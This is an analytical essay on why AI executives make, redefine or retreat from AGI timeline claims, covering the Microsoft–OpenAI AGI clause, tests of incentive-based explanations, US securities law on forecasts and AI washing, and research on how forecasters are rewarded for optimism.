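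The idea that AI companies want to distract lawmakers from present-day problems doesn't fit OpenAI's October letter. Lehane wanted to override state rules on the security and safety of advanced models, but encouraged states to try out policies on child safety, AI literacy and jobs. A company seeking to distract lawmakers would have done the opposite. One person who replied to the post also questioned whether the two kinds of regulation compete, because many current harms come from the same mechanisms that could make AGI dangerous.

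An executive could both fear AGI and prefer rules that suit the company, so the sincere and sceptical readings may both be true. They lead to different predictions once there is a specific rule to support or oppose. In a later policy statement, OpenAI said that it would advocate international standards for when development should slow or stop, even if this held back its models. The statement didn't specify which companies would take part, what would make them slow down or who would check that they had. If a government proposes a rule that settles these questions and would restrict OpenAI more than its rivals, the response of OpenAI's lobbyists will be much better evidence of its leaders' beliefs than the June appeal was.

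## Reasons to play down or redefine AGI

Executives don't always gain by saying that AGI is near. Predicting it can bring regulation, and for several years the arrival of AGI would also have disrupted a contract worth tens of billions of dollars. An executive who wants to back away from such a prediction can give a later date, keep the date but lower the standard a system has to meet to count as AGI, or stop using the term.

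If an executive postpones a prediction about AGI, listeners can still check it when the new date passes. Lowering the standard for AGI makes the old prediction come true without any extra progress in AI, and dropping the term leaves listeners with nothing to check.

Altman's public statements about AGI shifted several times in about fifteen months. In late 2024 he said that AGI might arrive in 2025 (Goldman, 2025, *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift*). In August 2025 he told CNBC (2025) that AGI was "not a super useful term". Late that year he said on a podcast that "we built AGI" and that people hadn't really noticed. In February 2026 he again placed AGI in the future, calling it a "near-term thing", according to Reuters' *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract*.

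The last two statements can both be true only if AGI means something different in each. In August, Altman had also said that GPT-5 didn't meet his definition of AGI because it couldn't keep learning by itself. In early 2026 he still listed learning as one of AI's weaknesses, so OpenAI hadn't built AGI by his August standard.

### The AGI clause

In 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in return for a license that covered only its "pre-AGI technologies". The contract, which became public in 2026 as an exhibit in Musk's lawsuit, defines AGI almost exactly as OpenAI's charter does, according to *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026). OpenAI's board could decide that a system met the definition and end Microsoft's access. The aim was to prevent a single profit-seeking company from controlling a technology that might change the world.

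When Microsoft agreed to invest another $10 billion in OpenAI in 2023, the companies added a test called "Sufficient AGI". According to The Decoder's summary of a report by The Information, Microsoft's exclusive rights would end once OpenAI's board found its AI capable of earning investors the maximum profits they were entitled to. The maximum was about $100 billion, including $92 billion for Microsoft. The AI didn't need to have already earned the money, but Microsoft had to approve the method of deciding whether it could.

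The same $92 billion appears in a January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board, which a lawyer read out at the trial. GeekWire reports that a footnote raised the figure by 20% a year from 2025, which would take it to about $190 billion after four years. If the threshold for AGI rose with it, as The Decoder's account suggests, OpenAI's systems had to become more profitable every year to stay equally close to AGI.

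By mid-2025 Altman and other OpenAI executives thought they were close to being able to declare AGI, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI Microsoft rift hinges on how smart AI can get*. Microsoft wanted to remove the AGI clause and was withholding its approval of OpenAI's restructuring plan. One compromise under discussion was to replace AGI with superintelligence, which would have raised the threshold.

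In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (Microsoft, 2025). Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032 even if AGI came first. But it would lose access to OpenAI's confidential research methods when the panel verified AGI, or in 2030 if that came sooner. Verification would also end OpenAI's revenue payments to Microsoft and Microsoft's exclusive right to sell access to OpenAI's models through its cloud.

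On 27 April 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI changed the terms again. Microsoft (2026) said that OpenAI's payments would continue until 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a fixed total, which The Information put at $38 billion. Microsoft's licence still runs to 2032 but is no longer exclusive. Willison (2026) concluded that the AGI clause no longer applied.

| Terms | Who decided whether AGI had arrived | What OpenAI gained from an early declaration | What Microsoft gained from a late one |
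|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI's board | Control of its most advanced technology | Longer access to new models |
| 2023 addition | OpenAI's board, using a method Microsoft approved | An end to Microsoft's exclusive rights | Longer exclusive rights |
| October 2025 | An expert panel | An end to revenue payments and cloud exclusivity | More revenue, longer exclusivity and perhaps longer access to research |
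| April 2026 | Nobody | Nothing | Nothing |

Suppose OpenAI has revenue of $50 billion a year and pays Microsoft 20% of it, about the share that Reuters reports. Under the October 2025 terms, OpenAI would save $10 billion if the panel verified AGI a year earlier. Microsoft would lose that $10 billion, but it owned about 27% of OpenAI, so its shares might gain up to $2.7 billion, leaving a net loss of at least $7.3 billion.

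Declaring AGI early was risky for OpenAI too. In 2025 it needed Microsoft's consent to restructure, and it would probably have faced a lawsuit if it had declared AGI on weak evidence. It may have gained more from being able to threaten a declaration than from making one, and the threat only required its executives to sound as if the company was close to AGI.

Reuters compares the AGI clause to early catastrophe bonds, which let insurers pass the cost of a disaster on to investors. Vague terms led to long legal disputes, so issuers moved to triggers that anyone can observe, such as wind speed at a named place. Microsoft and OpenAI made a similar change when they replaced AGI as a trigger with calendar dates and a sum of money.

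### The same models, opposite claims

Altman and Nadella could both study OpenAI's models in 2025, and each said what suited his company under the clause. Altman said AGI was in sight. Nadella dismissed self-declared AGI as benchmark hacking and told Patel (2025) that the real test was the world economy growing by 10% a year. He put growth in developed countries at about 2%. In the same interview, he said that businesses take years to reorganise around a new technology, so AI could match people at most work long before growth reached 10%. Under his test, Microsoft would have kept its rights for much longer.

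Nadella may have had reasons other than the clause for his view. He was also explaining why Microsoft shouldn't build data centres faster than customers would pay for them, and he didn't propose economic growth as a test for the contract. Microsoft's own researchers had claimed in a paper that GPT-4 showed "sparks of AGI", which was against Microsoft's interest under the clause. A critic could answer that the paper helped Microsoft sell GPT-4, but by that reasoning almost anything Microsoft published would fit the theory that its interests shape what it says about AGI.

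The partnership had also stopped Microsoft from pursuing AGI itself. Nine days after the October revision lifted that restriction, the company announced a team to build superintelligence, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft to Pursue Superintelligence After OpenAI Deal* (2025). The fact that Microsoft hadn't been trying to build AGI before then is therefore poor evidence that its leaders thought AGI was far away.

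### Amazon's $35 billion

OpenAI may have a newer financial reason to declare AGI early. In February 2026, Amazon agreed to invest $15 billion in the company and up to $35 billion more later. Reuters' *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* (2026) cites a report, made during the negotiations, that the $35 billion might depend on either AGI or a public offering. The final agreement includes a milestone that would require Amazon to pay within five business days, but the public filing omits what the milestone is (GeekWire, *How Amazon's $50B OpenAI deal actually works*).

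Altman told CNBC that OpenAI was "not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached". That doesn't rule out an AGI milestone in Amazon's deal, because this milestone would start a payment rather than stop one. However, Amazon can buy the remaining shares at any time, and it would probably want them anyway if everyone agreed that OpenAI had built AGI. An AGI milestone would therefore matter most if OpenAI said that it had reached AGI and Amazon doubted it.

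### The retreat from the word in 2025

In the same week that OpenAI launched GPT-5, which many people found disappointing, Altman said that AGI was not a useful term. Goldman attributes the industry's wider move away from the term largely to that launch and to fears that progress was slowing. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, said in April that AGI would arrive within three to five years, but by August he was urging Silicon Valley to stop fixating on superhuman AI.

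Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, told Goldman that Altman had a different motive, which was to avoid regulation. He said it was smarter for companies "to just talk about AGI in private with their investors". Nick Patience, an analyst at the Futurum Group, told CNBC that people who needed to raise huge sums were promoting the idea of AGI. If Patience was right, Altman had a financial reason not to play the term down that month, because OpenAI was reportedly preparing a share sale at a valuation of $500 billion.

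Altman's explanation was that people use several definitions of AGI, and that a definition based on doing much of the world's work keeps shifting because work changes. He had made similar complaints well before GPT-5. In November 2024 he said that asking whether a system was AGI or not had become "too coarse", and in January 2025 he called AGI "a very sloppy term" (PYMNTS's *Sam Altman*). Yet in the same month he wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI.

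His complaint about the definitions is correct, even if he made it to avoid regulation. But he could have solved the problem by choosing one definition and giving a date for it, instead of dropping the word.

### Softer talk about jobs in 2026

As OpenAI and Anthropic prepared to go public in mid-2026, their leaders became more reassuring about jobs. Amodei had warned of a "white-collar bloodbath", but now said cheaper AI could create new demand for workers. Altman said he and his team had been right about the technology but "pretty wrong" about its effect on white-collar work, which they had evidently expected to be more disruptive. Axios' *AI evangelists chill out on worker-bloodbath rhetoric* quotes the podcast host Steve Dowling, who thought executives' predictions were "part fundraising" and perhaps partly ego.

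Both men had changed their forecasts of what AI would do to jobs, but neither was giving a later date for AGI, and Altman stood by his technical predictions. Someone can expect AGI next year and still expect employers to adopt it slowly.

Investors may not prefer the softer message. Anthropic's estimate of a $30 trillion market mostly counted what employers now pay people, so a warning that AI will replace workers makes that market sound more realistic. But the public had become angrier about AI, and investors might worry about boycotts or new laws. In its prospectus that October, Anthropic still predicted unusually large economic disruption.

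Altman and Amodei may have learned from events. If the models improved as much as they had expected but companies kept employing people, an honest forecaster would keep the technical forecast and change the one about jobs. Altman did this and admitted that he had made a mistake. He and Amodei could have changed their minds at about the same time because they saw the same evidence, but they also faced the same stock market, and we can't tell from the timing alone which mattered more.

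### Can the argument from incentives be wrong?

A critic can find a selfish reason for almost anything that an AI executive says:

| Statement | Explanation from self-interest |
|---|---|
| AGI is near | It attracts investors and recruits |
| AGI is far away | It calms regulators, and under the clause it protected Microsoft's licence |
| AGI has arrived | It sells today's products, and under the clause it strengthened OpenAI's hand |
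| AGI is not a useful term | It avoids regulation and embarrassment over missed dates |
| AI will replace many workers | It makes the market look enormous |
| AI will create new work | It calms the public before a share sale |

Each explanation is plausible, and some may be true. But an executive's statement is not evidence for an explanation based on incentives if that explanation would have fitted the opposite statement equally well.

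A critic can avoid this problem by giving probabilities in advance. Suppose that, before August 2025, a critic who thinks Altman says what serves his interests had given a 60% chance that he would disown the word AGI that month and a 40% chance that he wouldn't, while a defender who thinks he says what he believes had given 30% and 70%. Someone who found the two views equally likely beforehand should favour the critic's view by two to one after hearing Altman disown the word. If he had kept using it, they should have favoured the defender's view by seven to four. The critic can't claim a 90% chance of both outcomes, because the two probabilities have to add up to 100%.

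To make a useful prediction, the critic also has to specify which interest matters, and should take it from a contract or filing instead of inferring it from the statement. The critic should predict which way the claim will move when that interest changes, over a period when the evidence about AI changes little, and has to say beforehand what result would count against the theory.

The end of the AGI clause allows a rough test of this kind. If the clause was the main reason OpenAI's leaders talked about AGI, they should have become less eager to announce it after April 2026, when doing so could no longer gain them anything from Microsoft. Yet Brockman announced the AGI era that September. This counts against the clause as the main motive. The evidence isn't decisive, because Astra was a far better model than its predecessors. A critic might reply that Brockman was now thinking about OpenAI's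 public offering. The critic may be right, but raising the offering only after the prediction about the clause has failed means adding a second motive to explain away the failure.

OpenAI plans to list its shares in 2027, so critics still have time to predict what its executives will say around the offering. For example, they could predict that the executives will give earlier dates for AGI in the six months before the sale than in the six months after it, and that the difference will be larger than any change in the forecasts of people with no shares to sell. If the executives' dates stay the same or move later before the sale, the critics should accept that this prediction failed, even if they can think of a selfish reason for the later dates.

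## When a timeline claim can break securities law

Comparisons of executives' forecasts before and after a share sale have to allow for the influence of lawyers. In the United States, investors can sue over false or misleading statements, and before an offering a company can face legal trouble even for true ones. But an executive doesn't break the law just by predicting the wrong date for AGI.

### The main rules

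Most investors who sue over false statements use Rule 10b-5, which prohibits fraud in connection with buying or selling securities. The rule covers shares in a private startup as well as shares on a stock exchange. An investor has to prove that:

1. The defendant made a false or misleading statement.
2. The statement was material, meaning that a reasonable investor would have thought it important.
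3. The defendant meant to deceive investors or was extremely reckless (lawyers call this scienter).
4. The investor relied on the statement when buying or selling shares.
5. The investor lost money because of it.

Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 makes it much easier to sue over a prospectus. Buyers need to show only that it contained a material statement that was false or misleading when the offering took effect. They don't have to prove that anyone meant to deceive them, and most don't need to have read the document. If a false statement in Anthropic's prospectus came to light and the shares fell from the offer price of $83 to $60 as a result, buyers could claim about $22.5 billion.

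Courts reject claims over puffery, meaning statements too vague for a reasonable investor to rely on. Son's remark that AGI was coming "very, very soon" would probably count as puffery. An executive who gives a date, such as "by early 2027", takes a greater legal risk because the claim is much more specific.

Most forecasts are also opinions. In *Omnicare* (2015), a Section 11 case, the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion isn't false merely because it proves wrong. But an opinion can break the law if the speaker doesn't hold it, or if the speaker leaves out facts about its basis that a reasonable investor would expect to hear. The Court's example was a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having asked a lawyer. Similarly, an executive who says "we expect powerful AI by early 2027" might mislead investors by not mentioning that the company's own researchers had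 settled on 2032.

In 1995 Congress added a safe harbor for forward-looking statements. The U.S. Code contains two nearly identical versions, one for suits under Rule 10b-5 and the other, *Application of safe harbor for forward-looking statements*, for suits over a prospectus. A company isn't liable for a statement if it labels it as forward-looking and adds meaningful warnings about what could go wrong. Even without warnings, it isn't liable unless the investor proves that the executive actually knew the statement was false, and proving recklessness isn't enough.

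Either condition is sufficient. Read literally, a company with good enough warnings is therefore safe even if its chief executive didn't believe the forecast.

The safe harbor protects only companies that already have to file regular reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and it excludes statements made in connection with an initial public offering. It also applies only to private lawsuits, so the SEC can still bring a case.

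Companies outside the safe harbor can use "bespeaks caution", an older defence that judges developed. The law firm Venable explains in *Forward-Looking Statements* (2024) that private companies can use it too. They generally need adequate warnings and must not have intended to deceive anyone.

### One sentence in four settings

Suppose the chief executive of an AI company says "we expect powerful AI by early 2027", and it doesn't arrive.

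If the executive says this on a podcast while the company is private, hardly any listeners can sue, because few of them own shares in it. Someone who did buy shares would have to prove that they relied on the podcast, and that the executive either didn't believe the date or deceived them about its basis. Proving the executive's disbelief or deception would be very hard without internal documents.

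An investor who saw the sentence in a pitch deck could more easily show that it was part of the sale, but would still have to prove deception or extreme recklessness. A venture capital fund that spent weeks studying the company might also struggle to persuade a judge that it had relied on one line about 2027. The company may also have included warnings in the deck.

In a prospectus, the same sentence would expose the company to much more legal risk. Buyers wouldn't have to prove intent, and the safe harbor wouldn't apply. They would still have to meet the *Omnicare* standard, so a sincere prediction with a reasonable basis wouldn't become illegal just because powerful AI arrived late. But if the company had left out an internal forecast of 2032, buyers could win even if the omission was an honest mistake.

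If an executive predicts a date for transformative AI on an earnings call after the company has listed, shareholders could sue as a group even if they hadn't listened, because courts usually presume that the price of a widely traded share reflects public statements. The company could still use the safe harbor, but for a spoken forecast the executive has to say that it is forward-looking and that results might differ, and point listeners to a written document that explains the risks. Shareholders would then have to show that the warnings weren't meaningful and that the executive knew the date was false.

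Plaintiffs might also argue that the sentence isn't a forward-looking statement in the legal sense. The definition covers a company's plans for its products and the assumptions behind its financial projections. "We expect to build powerful AI by early 2027" easily fits that definition. "We expect powerful AI by early 2027" could be a prediction about the whole industry, so a judge would have to decide whether the company's financial projections depended on it.

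| Setting | Main rule | Must investors prove deception or recklessness? | Must they prove reliance? | Does the safe harbor apply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Podcast while private | Rule 10b-5 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Pitch deck | Rule 10b-5 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Prospectus for a first offering | Section 11 | No | Usually not | No |
| Earnings call after listing | Rule 10b-5 | Yes, and actual knowledge if the safe harbor applies | Courts usually presume it | Yes, with the right warnings |

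Companies respond to these differences. Companies and their banks generally remove financial forecasts from the presentations they give investors before an offering, according to *IPO Modernization* (2026), a letter to the SEC by two partners at the law firm Sidley Austin. Private companies have also joined the stock market by merging with a SPAC, a listed shell company that exists to buy a private one. These mergers weren't excluded from the safe harbor, and SPACs routinely published their targets' projections, according to Rose's *SPAC Mergers, IPOs, and the PSLRA's Safe Harbor*. Companies with more speculative prospects may have preferred SPACs in the first place, so the law may not explain the whole difference. Still, the difference supports the view that Anthropic could have left a date for powerful AI out of its prospectus for legal reasons alone.

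### Saying too much before an offering

A company also can't offer shares to the public before it files for the offering, and an "offer" can include publicity that stirs up interest in the shares. Lawyers call breaking this rule gun-jumping, and an executive could do it even with an accurate forecast. In 2004 Google had to add a *Playboy* interview with its founders to its prospectus because the magazine published it shortly before the shares went on sale.

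A separate protection covers statements a company makes more than 30 days before it files, but companies often don't know the filing date in advance. Sidley Austin's partners say many companies restrict their communications well beyond what the law requires. Companies that are already public can keep releasing the forward-looking information they regularly publish, but those preparing to list don't have that protection.

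This complicates the test of whether OpenAI's executives give earlier dates for AGI before its offering. If they stop giving dates shortly before the offering, they may be following legal advice, and we could infer little from their silence about what they believe. But the rules don't bar all public statements, as Anthropic's June post about recursive self-improvement shows.

### Has the safe harbor changed?

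Neither Congress nor the SEC appears to have extended the safe harbor to initial public offerings in 2025 or 2026. The statute still excluded them in April 2026 (PolicyRisk, *Application of safe harbor for forward-looking statements*, 2026). In July, Sidley Austin was still asking the SEC to support a legislative change.

The SEC may be able to act without Congress, because the exclusions apply only where the regulator hasn't provided otherwise by rule. Its chairman, Paul Atkins, wants to encourage more companies to go public, but his proposals concern other protections:

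- In February 2026 Atkins criticised companies for listing generic risks to protect themselves from lawsuits, as the law firm Foley reported in *SEC Chair Paul Atkins Pushes Risk Factor Reform* (2026). He suggested that they shouldn't be liable for failing to mention the effects of widely publicised events that are likely to affect most companies, according to Berman Tabacco's *SEC Chairman Highlights Shifting Priorities and Ongoing Changes at the SEC*.
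- In May the SEC proposed relaxing the gun-jumping rules so that companies could continue more of their ordinary communications around an offering (Croke Fairchild's *SEC Proposed Reforms to Registered Offerings and Filer Status Framework* (2026)).

In September, lawyers at Cooley were still suggesting changes to these plans (Peinsipp, Avina and colleagues, 2026). If the SEC relaxes the gun-jumping rules before OpenAI lists its shares, Altman will be freer to talk about AGI in public, but giving a date for AGI in the company's prospectus will be as risky as before.

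### AI washing

The SEC has punished companies for AI washing, which means misleading investors or customers about what a company's AI does. In March 2024 it fined two investment advisers. Delphia paid $225,000 for falsely claiming that its AI used clients' personal data to choose investments. Global Predictions paid $175,000 over claims that included calling itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor".

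In January 2025 the SEC settled with Presto Automation, which sold a system for taking orders at drive-through restaurants. Presto had said that its AI removed the need for human order-takers, but most orders still needed human help. The SEC imposed no fine, partly because of Presto's poor finances.

A much more serious case involved Nate, a shopping app. In April 2025 the SEC and federal prosecutors charged its founder, Albert Saniger, with fraud. They alleged that he had raised more than $42 million by claiming that AI completed customers' purchases, when workers in the Philippines and elsewhere completed them by hand and the automation rate was effectively zero. Nate was a private company, so the case also shows that fraud law applies to executives whose companies aren't publicly traded.

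The law firm Armstrong Teasdale says that the SEC's enforcement division, under its current leadership, clearly distinguishes error from fraud, and that its future cases will most likely involve areas such as offering fraud and private markets. Under that policy, an executive who invents a product is an obvious target, unlike one who sincerely expects AGI too soon.

Private lawsuits have become more common too. Cornerstone Research, a consulting firm that tracks securities class actions with Stanford Law School, counted seven related to AI in 2023, 15 in 2024 and 12 in the first half of 2025.

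All four SEC cases were about what a product could do at the time. Investigators could check who was completing Nate's orders, but they have no equivalent way to check a predicted date.

### Cases about dates

Some investors have sued over predicted dates, though not over dates for AGI. In June 2025, Apple shareholders accused the company of understating how long it would take to add advanced AI to Siri. They alleged that Apple had no working prototype when it promoted the features. If so, they could argue that Apple had hidden the weak basis for its forecast, and not just missed the date.

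Tesla's investors had already sued over a missed target. In 2017 its executives said the company was "on track" to make 5,000 Model 3 cars a week by the end of the year, despite severe production problems, Teslarati reports. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld the dismissal of the case, according to the law firm Davis Polk (2021). The judges held that the safe harbor protected the production goal. They reasoned that announcing any goal implies it is achievable, so the safe harbor would be useless if investors could sue over that implication.

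By the same reasoning, a listed AI company could probably announce a goal of building powerful AI by 2027 without breaking securities law, even if its engineers were having serious trouble. It would face more legal risk if it falsely claimed to have already solved a particular problem.

### Tesla's self-driving claims

The closest test of a timeline claim about AI is another suit against Tesla, over what Musk said about self-driving cars between 2019 and 2023. Investors objected to statements about the technology's safety, its abilities, and when Tesla would achieve full autonomy. A district judge dismissed the case in September 2024, finding that most of the statements were protected by the safe harbor, too general, or not false when Musk made them (Bloomberg Law, *Tesla, Musk Get Investor Lawsuit Over Self-Driving Tech Tossed*, 2024). The investors amended their complaint, lost again and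 appealed.

The investors lost their appeal in *Oakland County Voluntary Employees' Beneficiary Association v. Tesla Inc* in December 2025. The Ninth Circuit considered eight statements about timing. It held that at least four were clearly opinions, and that the investors hadn't given enough reason to think Musk didn't honestly believe his own dates.

The investors' best evidence was that Tesla had been more cautious with California's Department of Motor Vehicles than Musk was with the public. The judges weren't persuaded, because Tesla had told officials only that Musk was "extrapolating on the rates of improvement", not that his timeline was impossible. Some of Tesla's letters to the department also came after the statements they were supposed to disprove.

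The investors also pointed to Musk's share sales, which brought in about $39.4 billion over the period, according to Insurance Journal (2024). The appeals judges held that a financial motive wasn't enough to show fraud, either alone or alongside the other evidence. Musk had sold after the bad news came out, and he needed cash to buy Twitter. The judges also thought Tesla's repeated warnings about delays made deliberate deception less likely. In January 2026 they refused to rehear the case (Mealey's *9th Circuit Won’t Rehear Case Alleging Tesla Misled About Self-Driving Technology* (2026)).

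The decision isn't a binding precedent, but AI executives could use the same defences. They also extrapolate from rates of improvement, and Anthropic has published far more alarming warnings than Tesla did. An investor would probably need an email or a witness to show that an executive privately expected a later date. But in most securities fraud cases, investors can't demand a company's internal documents until a judge has let the case go ahead. An executive who lies about a date and never writes down the one they actually expect is therefore quite safe from shareholder lawsuits.

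Outside a prospectus, securities law adds little to the risk of naming a date insincerely. This weakens the argument that executives must believe their dates because giving false ones is too risky. The Tesla ruling doesn't show that Musk was sincere, because the judges decided only that the investors hadn't alleged enough for the case to continue.

Tesla's customers have got further in court than its investors. In August 2025 a federal judge let California drivers who had paid for "Full Self-Driving" sue as a group over Tesla's claims about what their cars could do. They are suing under consumer protection law, so they needn't meet the special requirements for securities fraud. Tesla asked the Ninth Circuit to undo the decision, arguing that the drivers hadn't shown that buyers saw the statements (Mealey's *Tesla Says Certified Class Did Not Prove Members Saw ‘Self-Driving’ Claim* (2026)).

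California's motor vehicle regulator also won a case against Tesla over the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving". In December 2025 the regulator adopted a judge's finding that Tesla's marketing was deceptive, but gave the company time to change it and avoid a suspension of its licence to sell cars. In February 2026 the regulator said Tesla had complied and could keep its licence. The case was about how Tesla described the cars it was already selling, so the regulator didn't have to prove what Musk believed about the future.

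## What missed predictions cost executives

Securities law rarely punishes executives for predicting the wrong date for AGI. The argument that they must believe their predictions therefore depends mainly on the assumption that a missed date would damage their credibility and that this would hurt them. But people may not notice the miss, and those who do may have no power over the executives.

The public can stop using a company's products or ask politicians to regulate it, but few people remember what an executive predicted three years ago. Investors have more power, because they can pay less for shares or press the board to replace the chief executive. Employees can leave, and they often learn that a date will slip long before it does. Specialists are the most likely to notice a missed prediction and explain it publicly, but a company can lose the respect of most AI researchers and still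 have plenty of money and customers.

### Do boards punish bad forecasts?

The best evidence that inaccurate forecasts can lead to executives losing their jobs comes from Lee, Matsunaga and Park (2012), in *Management Forecast Accuracy and CEO Turnover*. They found that poorly performing companies were more likely to change their chief executive when managers' forecasting errors were larger. The link was concentrated among chief executives who were easier for the board to remove.

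Forecasts that were too low carried the same risk as those that were too high, so boards don't seem to have punished exaggeration in particular. The paper's explanation is that boards treated a bad forecast as a sign that the chief executive wasn't good at anticipating events.

The leaders of AI companies are better protected than most of these chief executives. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about twelve times that of a year earlier (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). A board is unlikely to dismiss a chief executive over a missed AGI prediction while sales are growing that fast. Anthropic's co-founders also hold just over half the votes on most shareholder matters, which would give them some protection even if sales collapsed.

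A bold promise can still hurt an executive by raising expectations. Farrell and Whidbee (2003), in *Impact of firm performance expectations on CEO turnover and replacement*, found that boards deciding whether to replace a chief executive considered how far performance differed from expectations, especially when analysts agreed about the company's earnings or when many analysts followed it. Analysts agree far more about next quarter's profit than about when AGI will arrive, so a board has no shared expectation to judge a missed AGI date by.

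Employees' doubts may also be a warning sign. *The Information Asymmetry between Management* compares managers' forecasts with their employees' outlook. Companies where the two differed widely went on to perform worse and were more likely to change chief executive. Poor results, rather than employees' doubts, could explain the changes of chief executive. But the study also found that managers' forecasts reflect only part of what employees know, so outsiders have reason to ask whether an AI company's staff share its leader's timeline.

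### Rewards for optimism

Some forecasters gain from optimism even when they are no more accurate than their colleagues. *Analyzing the Analysts* (Hong and Kubik, 2003) used earnings forecasts by 12,336 analysts at 619 brokerage firms between 1983 and 2000. It had no data on the analysts' pay, so it tracked their moves between the ten or so most prestigious firms, such as Goldman Sachs, and the rest.

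Hong and Kubik found that analysts in the least accurate tenth were about 62% more likely than others to move down from a prestigious firm to a lesser one. After controlling for accuracy, they found that the most optimistic tenth were 38% less likely to move down and 90% more likely to move up.

The 90% figure is large partly because promotions were rare. In an average year, 2.7% of experienced analysts at lesser firms moved to a prestigious one. Being among the most optimistic raised that chance by about 2.5 percentage points, while being among the most accurate raised it by about 1.1.

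Brokerage firms earned commissions and fees when people bought shares, which probably explains why they valued analysts who made companies sound good. Inaccurate forecasts did less damage to an analyst's career when they covered companies whose shares the analyst's own firm had helped to sell, though the statistical evidence for this is weaker. They also did less damage during the stock market boom of 1996 to 2000. Hong and Kubik suggest that optimism helped analysts' careers more in those years too, but that difference isn't statistically significant.

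The owners of an AI company profit when other people want its shares, so they may tolerate an optimistic chief executive whose predicted dates slip. But unlike an analyst, who can simply issue a new forecast, a chief executive who ordered billions of dollars' worth of chips based on a predicted date still has to pay for them.

Boldness also seems riskier for people without an established reputation. In earlier work with Solomon, Hong and Kubik found that young analysts were more likely than older ones to leave the profession after inaccurate or bold forecasts. By that logic, an unknown founder would risk more than Altman by naming a date for AGI.

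### Fame and accuracy

The psychologist Philip Tetlock asked 284 experts to predict events over 20 years. Reason's *Expert Predictions Often Aren't* quotes the critic Louis Menand, who summarized the results by saying that experts who were better known and more frequently quoted tended to make less reliable guesses.

Tetlock distinguished "hedgehogs", who explain the world through one big idea, from "foxes", who draw on many. In WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game*, he said that hedgehogs had made more than their share of the most far-sighted predictions of the past 50 years, but were clearly less accurate overall. He largely agreed with the interviewer that people don't remember hedgehogs' mistakes very well.

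Fame doesn't necessarily make people worse at forecasting. Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton (*Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*) that experts who want media attention should be strident and claim to know more than they do. If journalists prefer confident guests, people who are already overconfident are more likely to become famous.

Even a spectacularly successful prediction can be a sign of a poor forecaster. In *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010), Denrell and Fang supported this idea with a mathematical model, two laboratory experiments and data from a *Wall Street Journal* survey of economists. The survey data covered about 50 economists' predictions from July 2002 to July 2005, and they counted an outcome as extreme if it was 20% above or below the average prediction. Economists who were better at predicting extreme outcomes had worse records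 overall. FT Alphaville's *Why Do We Keep Paying for Econ. Forecasts?* (2011) reports that the economist with the most correct extreme forecasts had "by far, the worst forecasting record".

Suppose 10 of 100 new products will become hits. A careful forecaster correctly predicts two of the hits and expects the other 98 products to fail, so makes eight mistakes. A reckless forecaster picks 50 products at random and calls them all hits. On average, five of them are, which leaves 45 false alarms and five missed hits, or 50 mistakes. Someone who remembers only the correctly predicted hits will think the reckless forecaster is better, because that forecaster got five and the careful one got two.

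In NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball*, Fang warns that companies may promote managers who made a series of extreme predictions on intuition and ignored the available data. The same caution applies to an AI executive whose reputation rests on one bold success. It applies less well to someone who predicted steady improvement in AI for a decade and was right most years, because a long record is less likely to be luck.

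### When a missed date costs little

Executives lose little from a wrong AGI date when the terms are vague, or when they will have sold shares or changed jobs before the date arrives. A distant date also protects them, because they can revise a five-year forecast every year, so listeners never test the original. And if people remember the correct predictions and forget the wrong ones, an executive who makes a bold prediction risks little and could gain a lot.

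Suppose an executive privately thinks there is a 10% chance of AGI within five years, and is deciding whether to predict it publicly. The prediction would make the executive's shares worth $50 million more now, and the executive could sell them. If it comes true, being known as a visionary will be worth another $200 million. If it fails, the embarrassment will cost $20 million. Both of those amounts are five years away, so at 15% a year they are worth about half as much today. In millions of dollars, the expected gain is

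50 + (0.1 × 99) − (0.9 × 10) ≈ 51.

The prediction would be worth making even without the $50 million, because the gain from being right is ten times the loss from being wrong.

An executive who sincerely saw a 60% chance of AGI would expect to gain about $106 million from the same prediction. Both executives do best by making it, so listeners can't tell which one is speaking. To deter the doubter, the penalty would have to exceed about $134 million, nearly seven times as large. A penalty above about $551 million would deter the believer too.

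Now suppose the two executives consider promising excellent profits next quarter, and again one sees a 10% chance of being right and the other a 60% chance. The promise also brings in $50 million now, but being right adds only $10 million, and being wrong costs $100 million almost at once.

| Public prediction | Expected gain for the doubter (10%) | Expected gain for the believer (60%) |
|---|---|---|
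| AGI within five years | +$51 million | +$106 million |
| Excellent profits next quarter | −$39 million | +$16 million |

Only an executive who believes the profits will come gains by promising them, so the promise is evidence to investors of what the executive believes. The defenders' argument therefore works for profit forecasts. For it to work for AGI forecasts, the penalty for a missed date would have to be much larger than in this example, and nobody has measured the actual penalty.

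### Investors do punish bad numbers

On 8 October 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI's revenue was running at nearly $50 billion a year, $20 billion less than earlier estimates. According to Euronews' *What happened to OpenAI's $20bn?* (2026), the news helped push the Nasdaq share index down 1.25% that day, although technology futures recovered the next. Nvidia's shares fell about 3% and Oracle's more than 5%.

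鲍 explains in *相差200亿！OpenAI营收被爆巨大预期差* that the $70 billion revenue estimate for OpenAI came from investors who were trying to compare the company with Anthropic, so OpenAI hadn't broken a promise. Anthropic counts sales made through cloud partners as revenue and OpenAI doesn't, so the investors adjusted OpenAI's figure to match. The adjusted figure then circulated as if it were OpenAI's own.

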